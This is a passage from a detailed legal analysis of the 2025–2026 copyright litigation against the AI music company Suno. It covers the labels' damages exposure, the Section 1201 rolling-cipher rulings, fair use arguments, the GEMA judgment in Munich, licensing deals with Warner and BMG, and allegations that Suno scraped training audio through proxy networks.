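| $200 (innocent) | $112,000 | $12.0 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

Suno could pay any of the sums in the first suit from the money it raised in June. In the second suit, the ordinary maximum is about six times Suno's annual revenue, and the wilful maximum exceeds the company's valuation. The circumvention claim would add far less, about $150 million at $2,500 per recording, assuming one act of circumvention for each.

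Suno presents its v6 models as a new start with the music industry. The labels also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

The strength of this claim depends on how Suno trained v6. If Suno reused its old copies of the labels' recordings, the claim would be much the same as the one about earlier models. If it instead trained v6 on songs generated by those models, the labels would have to argue that the original infringement also taints a model trained on the output, because they cannot object to mere imitations of their recordings. Music publishers would be in a better position, because some of the generated songs might infringe their compositions.

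Suno answered on 20 October. It again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP and again denied that this was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It said it did not know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings, and it repeated its main defences, including fair use and copyright misuse.

#### The motion to pause it

Ten days later, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he had decided fair use in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno argued that both suits involve the same conduct and defences, that Saylor had mentioned the possibility of a pause, and that the first suit might settle whether training was fair use and whether the law on circumvention covers YouTube's cipher. Suno promised to preserve the relevant data in the meantime. As of 2 December,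 the posts collected in *UMG Recordings v. Suno* by another AI case tracker, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, included no ruling on the motion.

A pause would save both sides much work on ownership and registration, which they might never need to do if Suno wins on fair use. Suno would still face the threat of billions in damages, so the labels would keep most of their bargaining power.

#### The current schedule

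On the day Suno filed its motion, Saylor changed the timetable in the first suit. Motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide an issue without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute, are now due on 22 June 2027. Initial expert reports are due on 28 January 2027. Both sides had until 20 November 2026 to gather facts about circumvention.

Many accounts of the case give an older deadline. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025) gives 14 August 2026, but the court later moved the deadline to 8 January 2027 and then to 9 April. Suno successfully opposed the 61,026 recordings, partly by arguing that they would delay a ruling on fair use, but the second suit and the circumvention claim have delayed the ruling anyway.

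### Copyright misuse

In its second defence, Suno accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights. A court can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to break competition law or to extend a monopoly beyond what copyright allows. A defendant can raise this defence even if the misuse did not harm it.

In 2024 Suno cited the federal board that sets music royalties, which had found that the major labels could use their combined market power to prevent price competition, and that their contracts with streaming services commonly discouraged those services from favouring cheaper music. Suno also alleged that the labels had pressed licensees to accept "no AI" terms and might have agreed among themselves, through the RIAA, not to deal with AI start-ups.

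The royalty findings show market power, but they concern online radio rather than AI. The alleged joint refusal to deal would be more serious, but Suno offered little evidence for it at that stage. A lasting boycott has also become harder to believe, because Warner has since licensed Suno, and both Warner and Universal have licensed Udio. Suno would need proof about the period before those licences, or about how the labels negotiate now. Even if the defence succeeded, it would depend on these labels' conduct, so it would not protect Suno against Elvis Presley Enterprises or Eight Mile Style.

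### The first rulings on AI training

Two judges in the Northern District of California, where the November suits are pending, ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. Both cases concerned books and chatbots.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reports that Anthropic obtained 7 million pirated copies of books and bought millions of print books to scan. It put both into a central library that it meant to keep forever, and chose books from it for training. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) held that training and scanning the purchased books were both fair use, but did not excuse the pirated library copies. The claims over those copies were heading for trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported,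 until the $1.5 billion settlement.

This division could hurt Suno. The labels allege that Suno trained on only part of the audio it collected. If Suno kept recordings it did not use, a ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily cover those copies. On the other hand, the labels had put their music on YouTube for anyone to play, whereas the pirate sites had no right to offer the books.

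In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented almost no evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought authors would often win with better evidence, and he criticised Alsup for paying too little attention to market harm.

Suno cites both decisions, in which the judges held that training an AI model is "transformative", meaning that it uses the original for a new purpose. But trial judges do not bind one another, so Saylor and the judge in the November suits can disagree with either decision. Some of Suno's older precedents have more force in California than in Massachusetts, because they come from the federal appeals court that covers California.

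*Concord v. Anthropic* is closer to Suno's situation because the plaintiffs are music publishers, including Universal's publishing arm. They sued in 2023 over song lyrics, which they say Claude can reproduce almost word for word. Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair* gave this as a reason to doubt that *Bartz* would help Anthropic much against them. Both sides asked Judge Eumi Lee for summary judgment in spring 2026, and she scheduled a hearing for 21 October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. That is about seven months after the publishers filed their motion, and a similar gap in the Massachusetts case would put Suno's hearing in January 2028.

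### Fair use for a music generator

#### Purpose

Suno says it copied recordings to learn what different kinds of music sound like, and that nobody owns a genre or style. It says people use the result to make songs that could not have existed before, and gives the examples of a man who sets his grandfather's poetry to music and a rapper who recreates the voice he lost in a car crash.

Suno's best precedent is probably *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The public never received those copies, and the appeals court held that they were fair use even though Accolade's games competed with Sega's. Accolade had no other way to reach the functional parts of the programs, which copyright does not protect. Suno makes the same argument about musical style.

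The labels reply that Suno wanted to imitate the expressive qualities of their recordings, not just learn technical facts about them. They rely on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned a portrait of Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph. The Supreme Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph, which counted against fair use. On this view, a pop song from Suno has the same purpose as any other pop song. Suno's marketing and pricing support this argument, since the company has advertised its output as "radio-quality music" and sells larger subscriptions to people who want to generate more.

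*Bartz* and *Kadrey* help Suno on this factor, but their reasoning applies less well to Suno than to Anthropic and Meta. People use chatbots to translate, write code and answer questions, and most of that work does not compete with novels, whereas a music generator produces music. Suno can still argue that a tool for making songs, like a synthesizer, has a different purpose from a song, although making a synthesizer does not usually require copying millions of records.

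#### The kind of work and the amount

The second factor favours the labels, but it also favoured the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, who lost on training.

Suno copied entire recordings, which would normally count against it under the third fair use factor. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted the copying of entire books, reasoning that training required it and that readers did not receive the copies. Suno can make the same argument if its songs do not give listeners substantial parts of the originals.

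The labels' tests now matter less as proof of training than as evidence of whether Suno's songs contain pieces of the labels' recordings. Most of the tests show Suno producing a familiar tune when a user enters the song's lyrics, which is weak evidence of copied audio. The CashMoneyAP sound is harder for Suno to explain as style, because it is one producer's audio signature and the user did not ask for it. But it is very short, and a single example does not show that Suno often reproduces its training data. The labels have reserved the right to claim that Suno's songs contain pieces of their recordings if they find evidence of it. Such evidence would badly damage Suno's fair use argument, which assumes that the finished songs are lawful.

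#### The market

The labels say that an advertiser or film-maker who would have paid to use a record can now generate something similar for almost nothing. But Section 114(b) already allows an advertiser with the rights to a composition to hire musicians to imitate a recording of it, so Suno can argue that competition from lawful imitations is not harm under copyright law. The labels can respond that Congress allowed people to imitate a record by performing the music again, but did not allow a company to copy millions of records to automate the imitation.

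They also claim the fees that Suno should have paid for training data. This reasoning is circular, because a copyright owner always loses a possible fee when someone makes fair use of a work. The loss counts only if the owner was entitled to charge. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument for this reason. Lee had raised a similar concern in March 2025, when she refused to order Anthropic to stop using the publishers' lyrics. She said the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had settled whether the use was fair, according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*.

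The labels now have better facts, because AI companies do pay for music. Suno told Axios that it shares revenue with its licensing partners (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Universal and Sony want to see the terms of Warner's agreement, arguing that what Suno pays now indicates what it avoided paying before. A magistrate judge sided with Suno, and the labels asked Saylor to overturn that decision, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. Actual deals prove that a market exists, but they do not fully solve the circularity, because a company may buy a licence to end a lawsuit or to get an artist's cooperation even if it believes that it could train without one.

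The labels' most promising argument is market dilution, the theory that Chhabria thought could often defeat fair use. It does not depend on any generated song copying a particular recording. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to how often each track is played, so plays of machine-made songs leave less for everyone else. Chhabria included songs among the works that AI could produce in overwhelming numbers. Alsup thought this kind of competition was no more a copyright problem than competition from schoolchildren who are taught to write and might later produce competing books.

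In their second suit, the labels cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily new uploads in July 2026. This is much stronger evidence that AI music is flooding the market than the plaintiffs had for AI books in *Kadrey*, but it covers only uploads. The labels still need to show that people listen to these tracks instead of the labels' music, and that a meaningful share of the tracks came from Suno.

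The labels also have to connect the harm to the copying. If Suno could have built a popular generator entirely from licensed music, generated music would have competed with the labels anyway, and it would be hard to blame the harm on the use of Universal's and Sony's recordings. Suno's v6 models may test this. If they were really trained without unlicensed music and remain just as popular, Suno can argue that using the recordings made little difference to the competition the labels face. The labels' allegation about how Suno trained v6 therefore matters to the fair use argument as well as the claim for damages. Suno can rely on v6 only to the extent that it can prove where the training music came from.

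Both sides will need data from the streaming services. On 27 October Suno asked the court to make Apple testify about its talks with the labels and about streaming fraud, in which people use bots to play tracks and collect royalties. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026) reports that Suno wants the evidence for its arguments about market harm and copyright misuse. If bots account for most plays of AI songs, Suno could argue that few real listeners have left the labels' artists for its music. But fraudulent plays that a service fails to catch still take money from the royalty pool, so the same data could help the labels.

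## The first court rulings on Suno, 2026

A Munich court is the only one to have decided whether Suno's training infringed copyright. It ruled against the company on 31 July 2026 in a case about six songs. American judges have so far decided only which claims against Suno may go forward.

A defendant in an American court can ask the judge to dismiss a claim before the plaintiff has proved anything. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly describe a breach of the law. A breach must be more than merely possible, but the plaintiff doesn't have to show that it is probable. If the claim survives, the plaintiff still has to prove the facts, and the defendant can still win with a defence such as fair use. Judges apply the same test when a plaintiff wants to add a claim to an existing suit and the defendant objects that the claim is hopeless.

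### The rolling cipher ruling

Universal and Sony wanted to add a circumvention claim to their first suit, alleging that Suno had used downloading tools to get past YouTube's rolling cipher, which hides the addresses of its media files. Suno replied that even if this were true, it would not be illegal, because the law does not prohibit bypassing that kind of protection.

Section 1201 forbids breaking a lock that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. An access lock keeps people from seeing or hearing the work unless they go through an approved process. According to a Copyright Office summary that Suno (2025) quoted, Congress made this distinction so that the public could continue to make fair use of works. If the cipher only prevents copying, the circumvention claim fails and Suno can defend its downloads as fair use.

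Judge Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, started from the statutory definition, under which a measure controls access if a person ordinarily needs "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. The measure doesn't have to keep everyone out, so one used on YouTube could still control access even though anyone can play a video there for free.

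Saylor relied on cases about encrypted film discs, especially *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017). VidAngel used outside software to decrypt discs instead of playing them on a licensed player. It argued that the encryption did not control access, since it could have watched the same discs lawfully. The federal appeals court that covers California disagreed, because permission to watch a disc on a licensed player does not include permission to decrypt it by other means. Saylor added that the discs would still be protected if the studios gave away a player with each one. The labels say YouTube's video player is the only authorised way to reach its files.

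Suno preferred *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), in which another appeals court compared a useless access control to a lock on the back door of a house with an unlocked front door. Lexmark claimed that its printers' check for Lexmark toner cartridges protected the printer software, but anyone who bought a printer could read the software straight from its memory. Suno said that free streaming was YouTube's unlocked front door. Saylor thought it reasonable to infer that streaming also goes through the cipher, and so is not unlocked, because the video player must somehow unscramble the hidden address to find the file.

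Saylor was less sure that Suno had circumvented YouTube's cipher. Earlier courts had held that using someone else's valid password without permission is not circumvention, because the lock still works as designed. Saylor said that the downloading tools might similarly use a key that YouTube issues, might bypass the cipher, or might do something in between. The labels therefore need evidence about how both the cipher and the tools work. If YouTube in effect gives the key to every visitor, Suno can compare using its tools to using a borrowed password. The labels can answer that VidAngel lost even though its software also decrypted discs that any licensed player could open.

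Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York had already let Sony's circumvention claim against Suno's rival Udio proceed despite the same objection about copying, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported in April. He ruled the same way in May for a group of independent musicians. These decisions make it unlikely that Suno can get such claims dismissed early, but neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court above Saylor has interpreted this part of the law.

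### Justice v. Suno

Two days after the cipher ruling, Saylor ruled on a suit by the country singer Tony Justice, his label and a publishing company. They hope to represent independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has been on streaming services since the start of 2021, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. Suno asked the judge to dismiss three of their four claims, leaving only the basic one, that it had copied their songs for training. That claim goes forward, and Suno will defend it as fair use.

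The circumvention claim survived for the reasons Saylor had just given in the labels' case. The claim under Tennessee's consumer protection statute failed. The plaintiffs said they had cited the statute by mistake and had meant to allege unfair competition under the state's common law, but the judge refused to let them change the claim in a brief (Saylor, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). They lost by default because they had not answered Suno's arguments against the statutory claim, including that federal copyright law preempts it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether federal law also preempts a Tennessee claim over a voice.

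The remaining claim concerned Suno's outputs. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to make derivative works, which are new works based on the original, such as a translation or a remix. The plaintiffs alleged that Suno had generated exact or nearly exact versions of their songs, but they did not identify any. They cited about 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs, and remarks by Suno's chief executive that they said showed the model could replicate real artists' vocals and songs.

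Suno said that this was not enough, because nobody can judge whether two songs are too similar without hearing both. It also noted that its generator was open to the public, so the plaintiffs could have looked for infringing songs themselves. Saylor replied that a plaintiff does not always have to produce the infringing work at this stage. If Suno's model had closely imitated so many other songs, he found it plausible that it had also imitated the plaintiffs' songs, whether or not the plaintiffs could produce a copy now.

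McBrearty (2026), in *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It*, objected that the plaintiffs had never had to present the song that supposedly copied theirs. This will be a serious problem for them at trial, where an inference from other people's songs will not be enough. The inference also looks weaker for little-known artists than for famous ones. Models tend to memorise material that is repeated many times in their training data, and a classic hit is likely to appear there in many copies and cover versions. Justice's song "Last of the Cowboys" has more than 8 million streams, but that does not mean Suno's training data contained it many times.

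Hellerstein was stricter with the independent musicians who sued Udio. He dismissed their derivative-work claim in May but let them try again, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (Whitford, 2026) describes a wider trend of judges requiring plausible similarity before letting claims about AI outputs proceed.

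### Why imitating a recording is not infringement

Saylor did not decide whether a Suno song can infringe a sound recording. The main obstacle to such a claim is Section 114(b), which he did not mention in his order. Suno (2025) had relied on that section in August, when it asked the court to dismiss the output claim in the original complaint. The plaintiffs then rewrote their complaint and added the publishing company, and Suno dropped the argument in its next motion, in October. Saylor described the plaintiffs as owning both compositions and recordings and did not rule on the two separately.

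The section permits an imitation only if it "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", so it does not protect a producer who copies a few seconds of the record itself. It also limits the owner's control over derivative works to those that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter the original's actual sounds.

Suno argued that it generates only new sounds and that its songs never contain samples of its training data, so none of them can infringe a recording. It cited *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a case about AI copies of recorded voices in which a federal court in New York discussed the same section. If Suno is right about how its generator works, its legal argument is strong, even for an output that most listeners would mistake for the original.

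The argument is weaker if a model has memorised part of a recording. Congress wrote the rule with human performers in mind, and it is unclear whether a passage that a model reconstructs almost exactly from its training data counts as an "independent" recording of "other" sounds. A simpler problem arises when a user uploads a record and asks Suno to rework it, because the result might contain sounds from that record.

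Another suit against Suno concerns musicians' AI "voiceprints" and likenesses rather than their recordings, so it is closer to Elvis Presley Enterprises' voice claim than the copyright rulings are. The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery brought it as a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Houghton (2026) reported on 30 November, in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, that a judge had refused to dismiss the suit and that the Chicks and 15 other artists had joined it.

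### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued Suno in Munich in January 2025. The case covered "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA sued over the compositions rather than the recordings, so it faced no obstacle like Section 114(b). The case concerned only the music, not the lyrics, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.

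#### The tests

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's lyrics and title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated the same prompt until they got a close match. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 attempts and "Big in Japan" took 124, while the other four songs each took between 4 and 14.

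The judges concluded that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorised the songs. Suno argued that its models contained only mathematical patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the resemblance. The court found the matches too long and complex to be accidental, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. It refused Suno's requests for expert evidence and compared the music itself, including bass figures and the substitution of a minor sixth for a major sixth.

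The evidence is stronger for some songs than for others. If someone generates 176 tunes for the same lyrics and keeps the closest, part of the resemblance may come from that selection. The rhythm of the lyrics also limits how a tune can go. These two factors explain a close match much less convincingly when it took only four attempts. Running the same test on famous songs that Suno had not trained on would show how much of the resemblance comes from selection and rhythm.

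#### Training and the model

Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs. Under German law, it relied on an exception that lets people copy works to analyse text and data. The court accepted that the exception covers converting music into a form that a computer can analyse, but ruled that it does not cover keeping the songs in the finished model, where they serve no further analysis. The judges found it irrelevant that the model stored the songs as probabilities rather than audio files, and compared this to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail but still contain a recognisable copy. Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, so the court treated the memorised songs as copies made there.

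The exception also requires lawful access to the work, and the court held that Suno lost lawful access by getting past YouTube's cipher. It found that the cipher was an effective protection measure under both German law and Section 1201. No American ruling on Suno has gone that far. But *GEMA v Suno AI* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) lists the circumvention among the largely undisputed facts of the German case. Suno denies it in Massachusetts, so the German finding is a poor guide to what an American court will decide after hearing evidence on it.

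Because the training had taken place in the United States, the Munich judges applied American law to it and ruled on fair use, which Saylor has not yet done. They found that all four fair use factors favoured the composers. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two Californian rulings in favour of AI developers, because the chatbots in those cases had not given users substantial copies of the books, whereas Suno's generator had produced recognisable versions of the songs.

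Their reasoning about the market was less careful. According to PPC Land, they noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024 and thought the effect on the market would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy. But most visitors do not enter the lyrics of "Daddy Cool", so the number of copies depends on how many people request these particular songs. Any harm also depends on whether people listen to the copies instead of the originals.

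#### Who was responsible for the outputs

Suno argued that GEMA had caused any infringement by writing the prompts. The court held Suno responsible because it had chosen the training data and designed the model, while the prompts did not specify the music. It also refused to treat Suno as a neutral host of its users' material. The court held that offering the model to the public infringed the composers' rights. It rejected a narrower claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a listener might need 176 attempts to get one.

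This answers Suno's 2024 defence against the labels, in which it suggested that they had infringed by entering the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode". A user who types in only the words has not supplied the tune. That point also applies in the United States, although an American court would have to reach the same conclusion under different rules.

#### The remedy

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works for training in the United States, stop storing them in its model, stop offering that model in Germany and stop distributing versions of the songs. Each breach could cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its infringing acts and the revenue from them since July 2023, and pay damages that the court has not yet calculated. These last two orders cover only three of the songs and the "Mambo No. 5" chorus.

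The judgment is not final. Suno said in August that it was considering its options, including an appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the injunction if it posts €150,000 in security for each of the four prohibitions. The order to stop offering the old model will matter less as Suno retires it, but the ban on training with the six songs could affect later models.

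Morrison Foerster expects an appeal to focus on whether GEMA's prompts were as open-ended as the court thought. The finding on memorisation is also open to challenge. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training images, though that decision is under appeal. Both rulings can be right, since one model may memorise works that another does not.

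### Owners of compositions in California

None of these rulings binds the federal court in Northern California, where the Presley and Eminem publishers have sued. But that court must follow *VidAngel*, which Saylor used to explain why a free player does not defeat an access control, and *MDY v. Blizzard*, from the same appeals court. *MDY* held that a lock on the servers of *World of Warcraft* did not control access to the game's code, graphics and sounds, because buyers already had access to these on their own computers. Suno can argue that YouTube resembles the game, and the publishers can argue that it resembles the discs in *VidAngel*.

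A circumvention claim is harder for a publisher because, even if a particular recording is available only through a locked player, the composition also exists in other recordings and sometimes in sheet music. Suno could argue that YouTube's cipher therefore doesn't control access to the composition, even if it controls access to the recording. The publishers could reply that Suno obtained the composition by bypassing the cipher, whatever other sources it could have used. Saylor did not have to consider this, because the labels in his case own recordings.

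Section 114(b) does not bar the publishers' claims over Suno's outputs. If they can present an output that reproduces a protected melody or lyric, they will also avoid the argument in *Justice* over missing examples. If they can't, they can cite *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which Saylor relied on. In that Northern California case about an image generator, the judge first dismissed the artists' output claims, then let them proceed in 2024 after the artists added evidence that the model could reproduce its training images.

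Music publishers have had mixed results in California so far. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the court first dismissed the publishers' rights-information claim and their claim that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement, but let both proceed after the publishers revised them (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025). In November 2026, a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, again allowing the publishers to revise their claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

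The Munich judgment is factually the closest to the November suits because it also concerns Suno, compositions and outputs. A California judge could find its reasoning persuasive, but the publishers would still have to prove for their own songs what GEMA proved for six others. They could use the same test, entering a song's lyrics without musical instructions to see whether Suno produces the original tune. This should work better for a ballad with a distinctive melody than for a rap song, because much of a rap composition is the lyrics the tester typed in.

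If the tests succeed, the publishers could also use them to distinguish *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, as the Munich court did. The first ruling on Suno in Northern California may come in an older case, because Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music already have suits against the company before Judge Rita Lin (PayAuthors, *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data*, 2026).

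## Licensing deals and new plaintiffs, November 2025 to October 2026

After Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, Universal and Sony continued their lawsuit and filed a second one in September 2026. BMG signed a licence in August 2026, while several smaller music companies went to court. In two new disputes that did not rely on copyright, a musicians' union demanded a share of the labels' AI money, and a group led by the singer Jason Isbell claimed that Suno was exploiting its members' identities.

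### Warner's settlement

Warner announced its agreement with Suno on 25 November 2025. Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026 and withdraw its current models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Free users would no longer be able to download their songs, and paying users would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno*.

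Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said artists and songwriters would have to opt in before Suno could use their "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs" (TheWrap, *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*). His list does not include recordings, and the promise covers new songs, not training. On that wording, a singer could stop Suno from offering her voice to fans but might not be able to stop Warner from licensing her records as training data.

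In September 2026 Kyncl told staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, declined to give Axios any figures. At Suno's February revenue of about $300 million a year, each 1% of revenue shared would be about $3 million, split among everyone with a claim to it.

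Universal made a deal with Suno's rival Udio a month before Warner settled with Suno. Udio's planned service will reportedly require users to choose a participating artist and recording to work from, and will give ownership of the results to the rights holders. Suno gives paying subscribers commercial rights in the songs they download. This difference may be why Universal licensed Udio while suing Suno. Sony has not settled with either company.

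### BMG's licence

BMG's deal with Suno came on 12 August 2026, less than two weeks after Suno lost to GEMA in Munich. It covers recordings and compositions, and BMG said artists and songwriters who choose to participate will be paid. The agreement also settles Suno's past use of BMG's music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. That settlement appears to cover the whole catalogue, including music by songwriters who don't opt in to future products.

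Suno has now agreed terms with a publisher for past use of that publisher's compositions, which gives the Presley and Eminem publishers a useful precedent in negotiations. The agreement does not show that the past use was unlawful.

BMG has also agreed to merge with Concord, the lead plaintiff in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. Music Business Worldwide expected the merger to close by the end of 2026. The combined company would then license its music to one AI developer while suing another, which suggests that large music owners decide whether to license or sue based more on the terms available than on any objection to AI training.

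### What changed in Suno's models and downloads

When Suno released v6 on 9 September, its chief executive, Shulman, said in *Introducing v6* (2026) that the company was working on products built around individual artists, who could choose to take part and be paid. Brody told Axios that Suno had built v6 from scratch and trained it on licensed Warner music and Suno's user data. Suno was only then starting to add music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe, which had blocked distribution of Suno songs as recently as April.

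"User data" could cover ratings, uploaded audio or songs people generated with the older models. If it includes generated songs, Suno may have trained v6 partly on the output of models trained without licenses, which is close to what Universal and Sony allege in their second suit. Brody also said v6 used technical knowledge and information about users' preferences from the earlier models. That use is harder to object to, because copyright does not protect what a company learns about making a good product.

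The limits on downloads took effect on 3 September. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) allows free users seven downloads in total, Pro subscribers 20 a month and Premier subscribers 60 a month. Premier subscribers who use Suno Studio, the company's production software, have no limit. The plan announced with Warner had given free users no downloads.

Suno said the limits would make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". The limits still allow a great deal of competition on streaming services, since 2 million subscribers downloading 20 songs each would export 40 million songs a month. Most people probably download far fewer, so the limits mainly affect heavy exporters, and the exemption for Suno Studio could let some of them keep exporting as much as before.

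### The musicians' union suit

The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York on 5 June 2026. The union represents many of the musicians who accompany the named artist on a record. These musicians usually do not own the recording, so a label can license it without asking them, but the union argues that its contract with the labels entitles them to payment when an AI company uses their work.

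The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) relies on a "new use" clause. Under this clause, a label that uses a record for a purpose the contract does not cover must pay the musicians what the relevant union agreement would have required if they had recorded it for that purpose. For certain uses, such as video games, the clause sets a percentage of licensing revenue. The label must also tell the union which recordings it has licensed, to whom and for what purpose. The union says that Universal and Warner have not provided the money or the information.

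Universal replied that the payment clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Universal argues that the musicians can claim only if another union agreement already sets a rate for the new use. The clause's wording supports this argument well, because the union has not identified an agreement that sets a rate for AI training. The union's demand for information looks stronger, since it can be entitled to a list of recordings even if nobody has agreed on a rate.

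Warner accused the union of using the lawsuit to gain an advantage in negotiations over their next contract, in which AI is a central issue. Judge Edgardo Ramos allowed both labels to seek dismissal and scheduled written arguments through 11 September. Suno is not a defendant, but the case could affect its future licences because a label that must share more of the proceeds with session musicians may ask for a higher price.

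### The smaller copyright plaintiffs

Independent musicians had already filed *Justice v. Suno* in Massachusetts. *Woulard v. Suno*, a similar proposed class action, followed in Illinois, so courts in different parts of the country could now disagree about the same training.

Poseidon Wave Media sued over 236 works and claims that its licensing income has fallen by nearly 80 per cent. The authors who lost to Meta in *Kadrey* had no comparable figure for harm to their market. Poseidon still has to show what caused the fall. Its customers may have moved to a cheaper human-made catalogue or another AI generator, so evidence that particular customers stopped buying licences and started using Suno would be more persuasive than the overall fall.

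Jamendo, a music platform based in Luxembourg, lets people listen to independent artists for free and sells licences for commercial use, which weakens any argument that music freely available online is free for a company to use. Because Jamendo already sells licences, its claim of lost income is less speculative than that of an owner who had never sold anything similar, although a licence to put a song in a video differs from a licence to train a model.

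### Gerencia 360 and the collection of training audio

Gerencia 360 Music, a Californian publisher and record label that specialises in regional Mexican and Latin music, sued Suno in the Northern District of California on 31 August 2026. Its first-named lawyer was Richard Busch of Adams & Reese. Adams & Reese and its co-counsel, Skaggs Faucette, later filed the Elvis suit in the same court, so Gerencia's complaint gives an early indication of how these lawyers hope to prove that Suno copied their clients' music.

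#### How the scraping allegedly worked

The major labels have focused on the software that Suno used to download files from YouTube. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) also addresses the earlier problem of making millions of requests without getting blocked. A website can easily recognise a machine that requests thousands of songs from a single internet address.

Gerencia alleges that Suno solved this problem with help from Bright Data, an Israeli company named as a second defendant. Bright Data sells access to a network of internet addresses, some of them in people's homes. Customers can spread their requests across the network so that they appear to come from many ordinary visitors. Other Bright Data products load web pages automatically and get past CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from machines. Gerencia says that Suno used such tools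 to take audio from YouTube and Deezer and lyrics from the website Genius, then added the material to its training data.

Most of the evidence comes from a hack of Suno that the news site 404 Media reported on 15 July 2026. One collection, called "youtube_music", reportedly contained more than 2 million clips totaling 113,879 hours. That is about three and a half minutes per clip, so the collection was probably mostly complete songs. It would be a small part of the tens of millions of recordings Suno has admitted using.

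The leak alone does not show that Suno copied Gerencia's catalogue. Gerencia infers this in its complaint from the scale of Suno's collection and from *The Atlantic*'s search tool, which lists many of Gerencia's works in datasets that AI companies have used. The inference is plausible for a catalogue with more than 6 billion streams, and Gerencia should be able to test it by searching Suno's training data, as Universal and Sony did.

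Gerencia also alleges that Suno bypassed logins and subscription barriers, including at the streaming service Tidal. This would contradict Suno's statement in the labels' first suit that it respected paywalls. The complaint's account of the hack supports the allegations about YouTube, Deezer and Genius much better than the one about Tidal.

#### The legal use of this account

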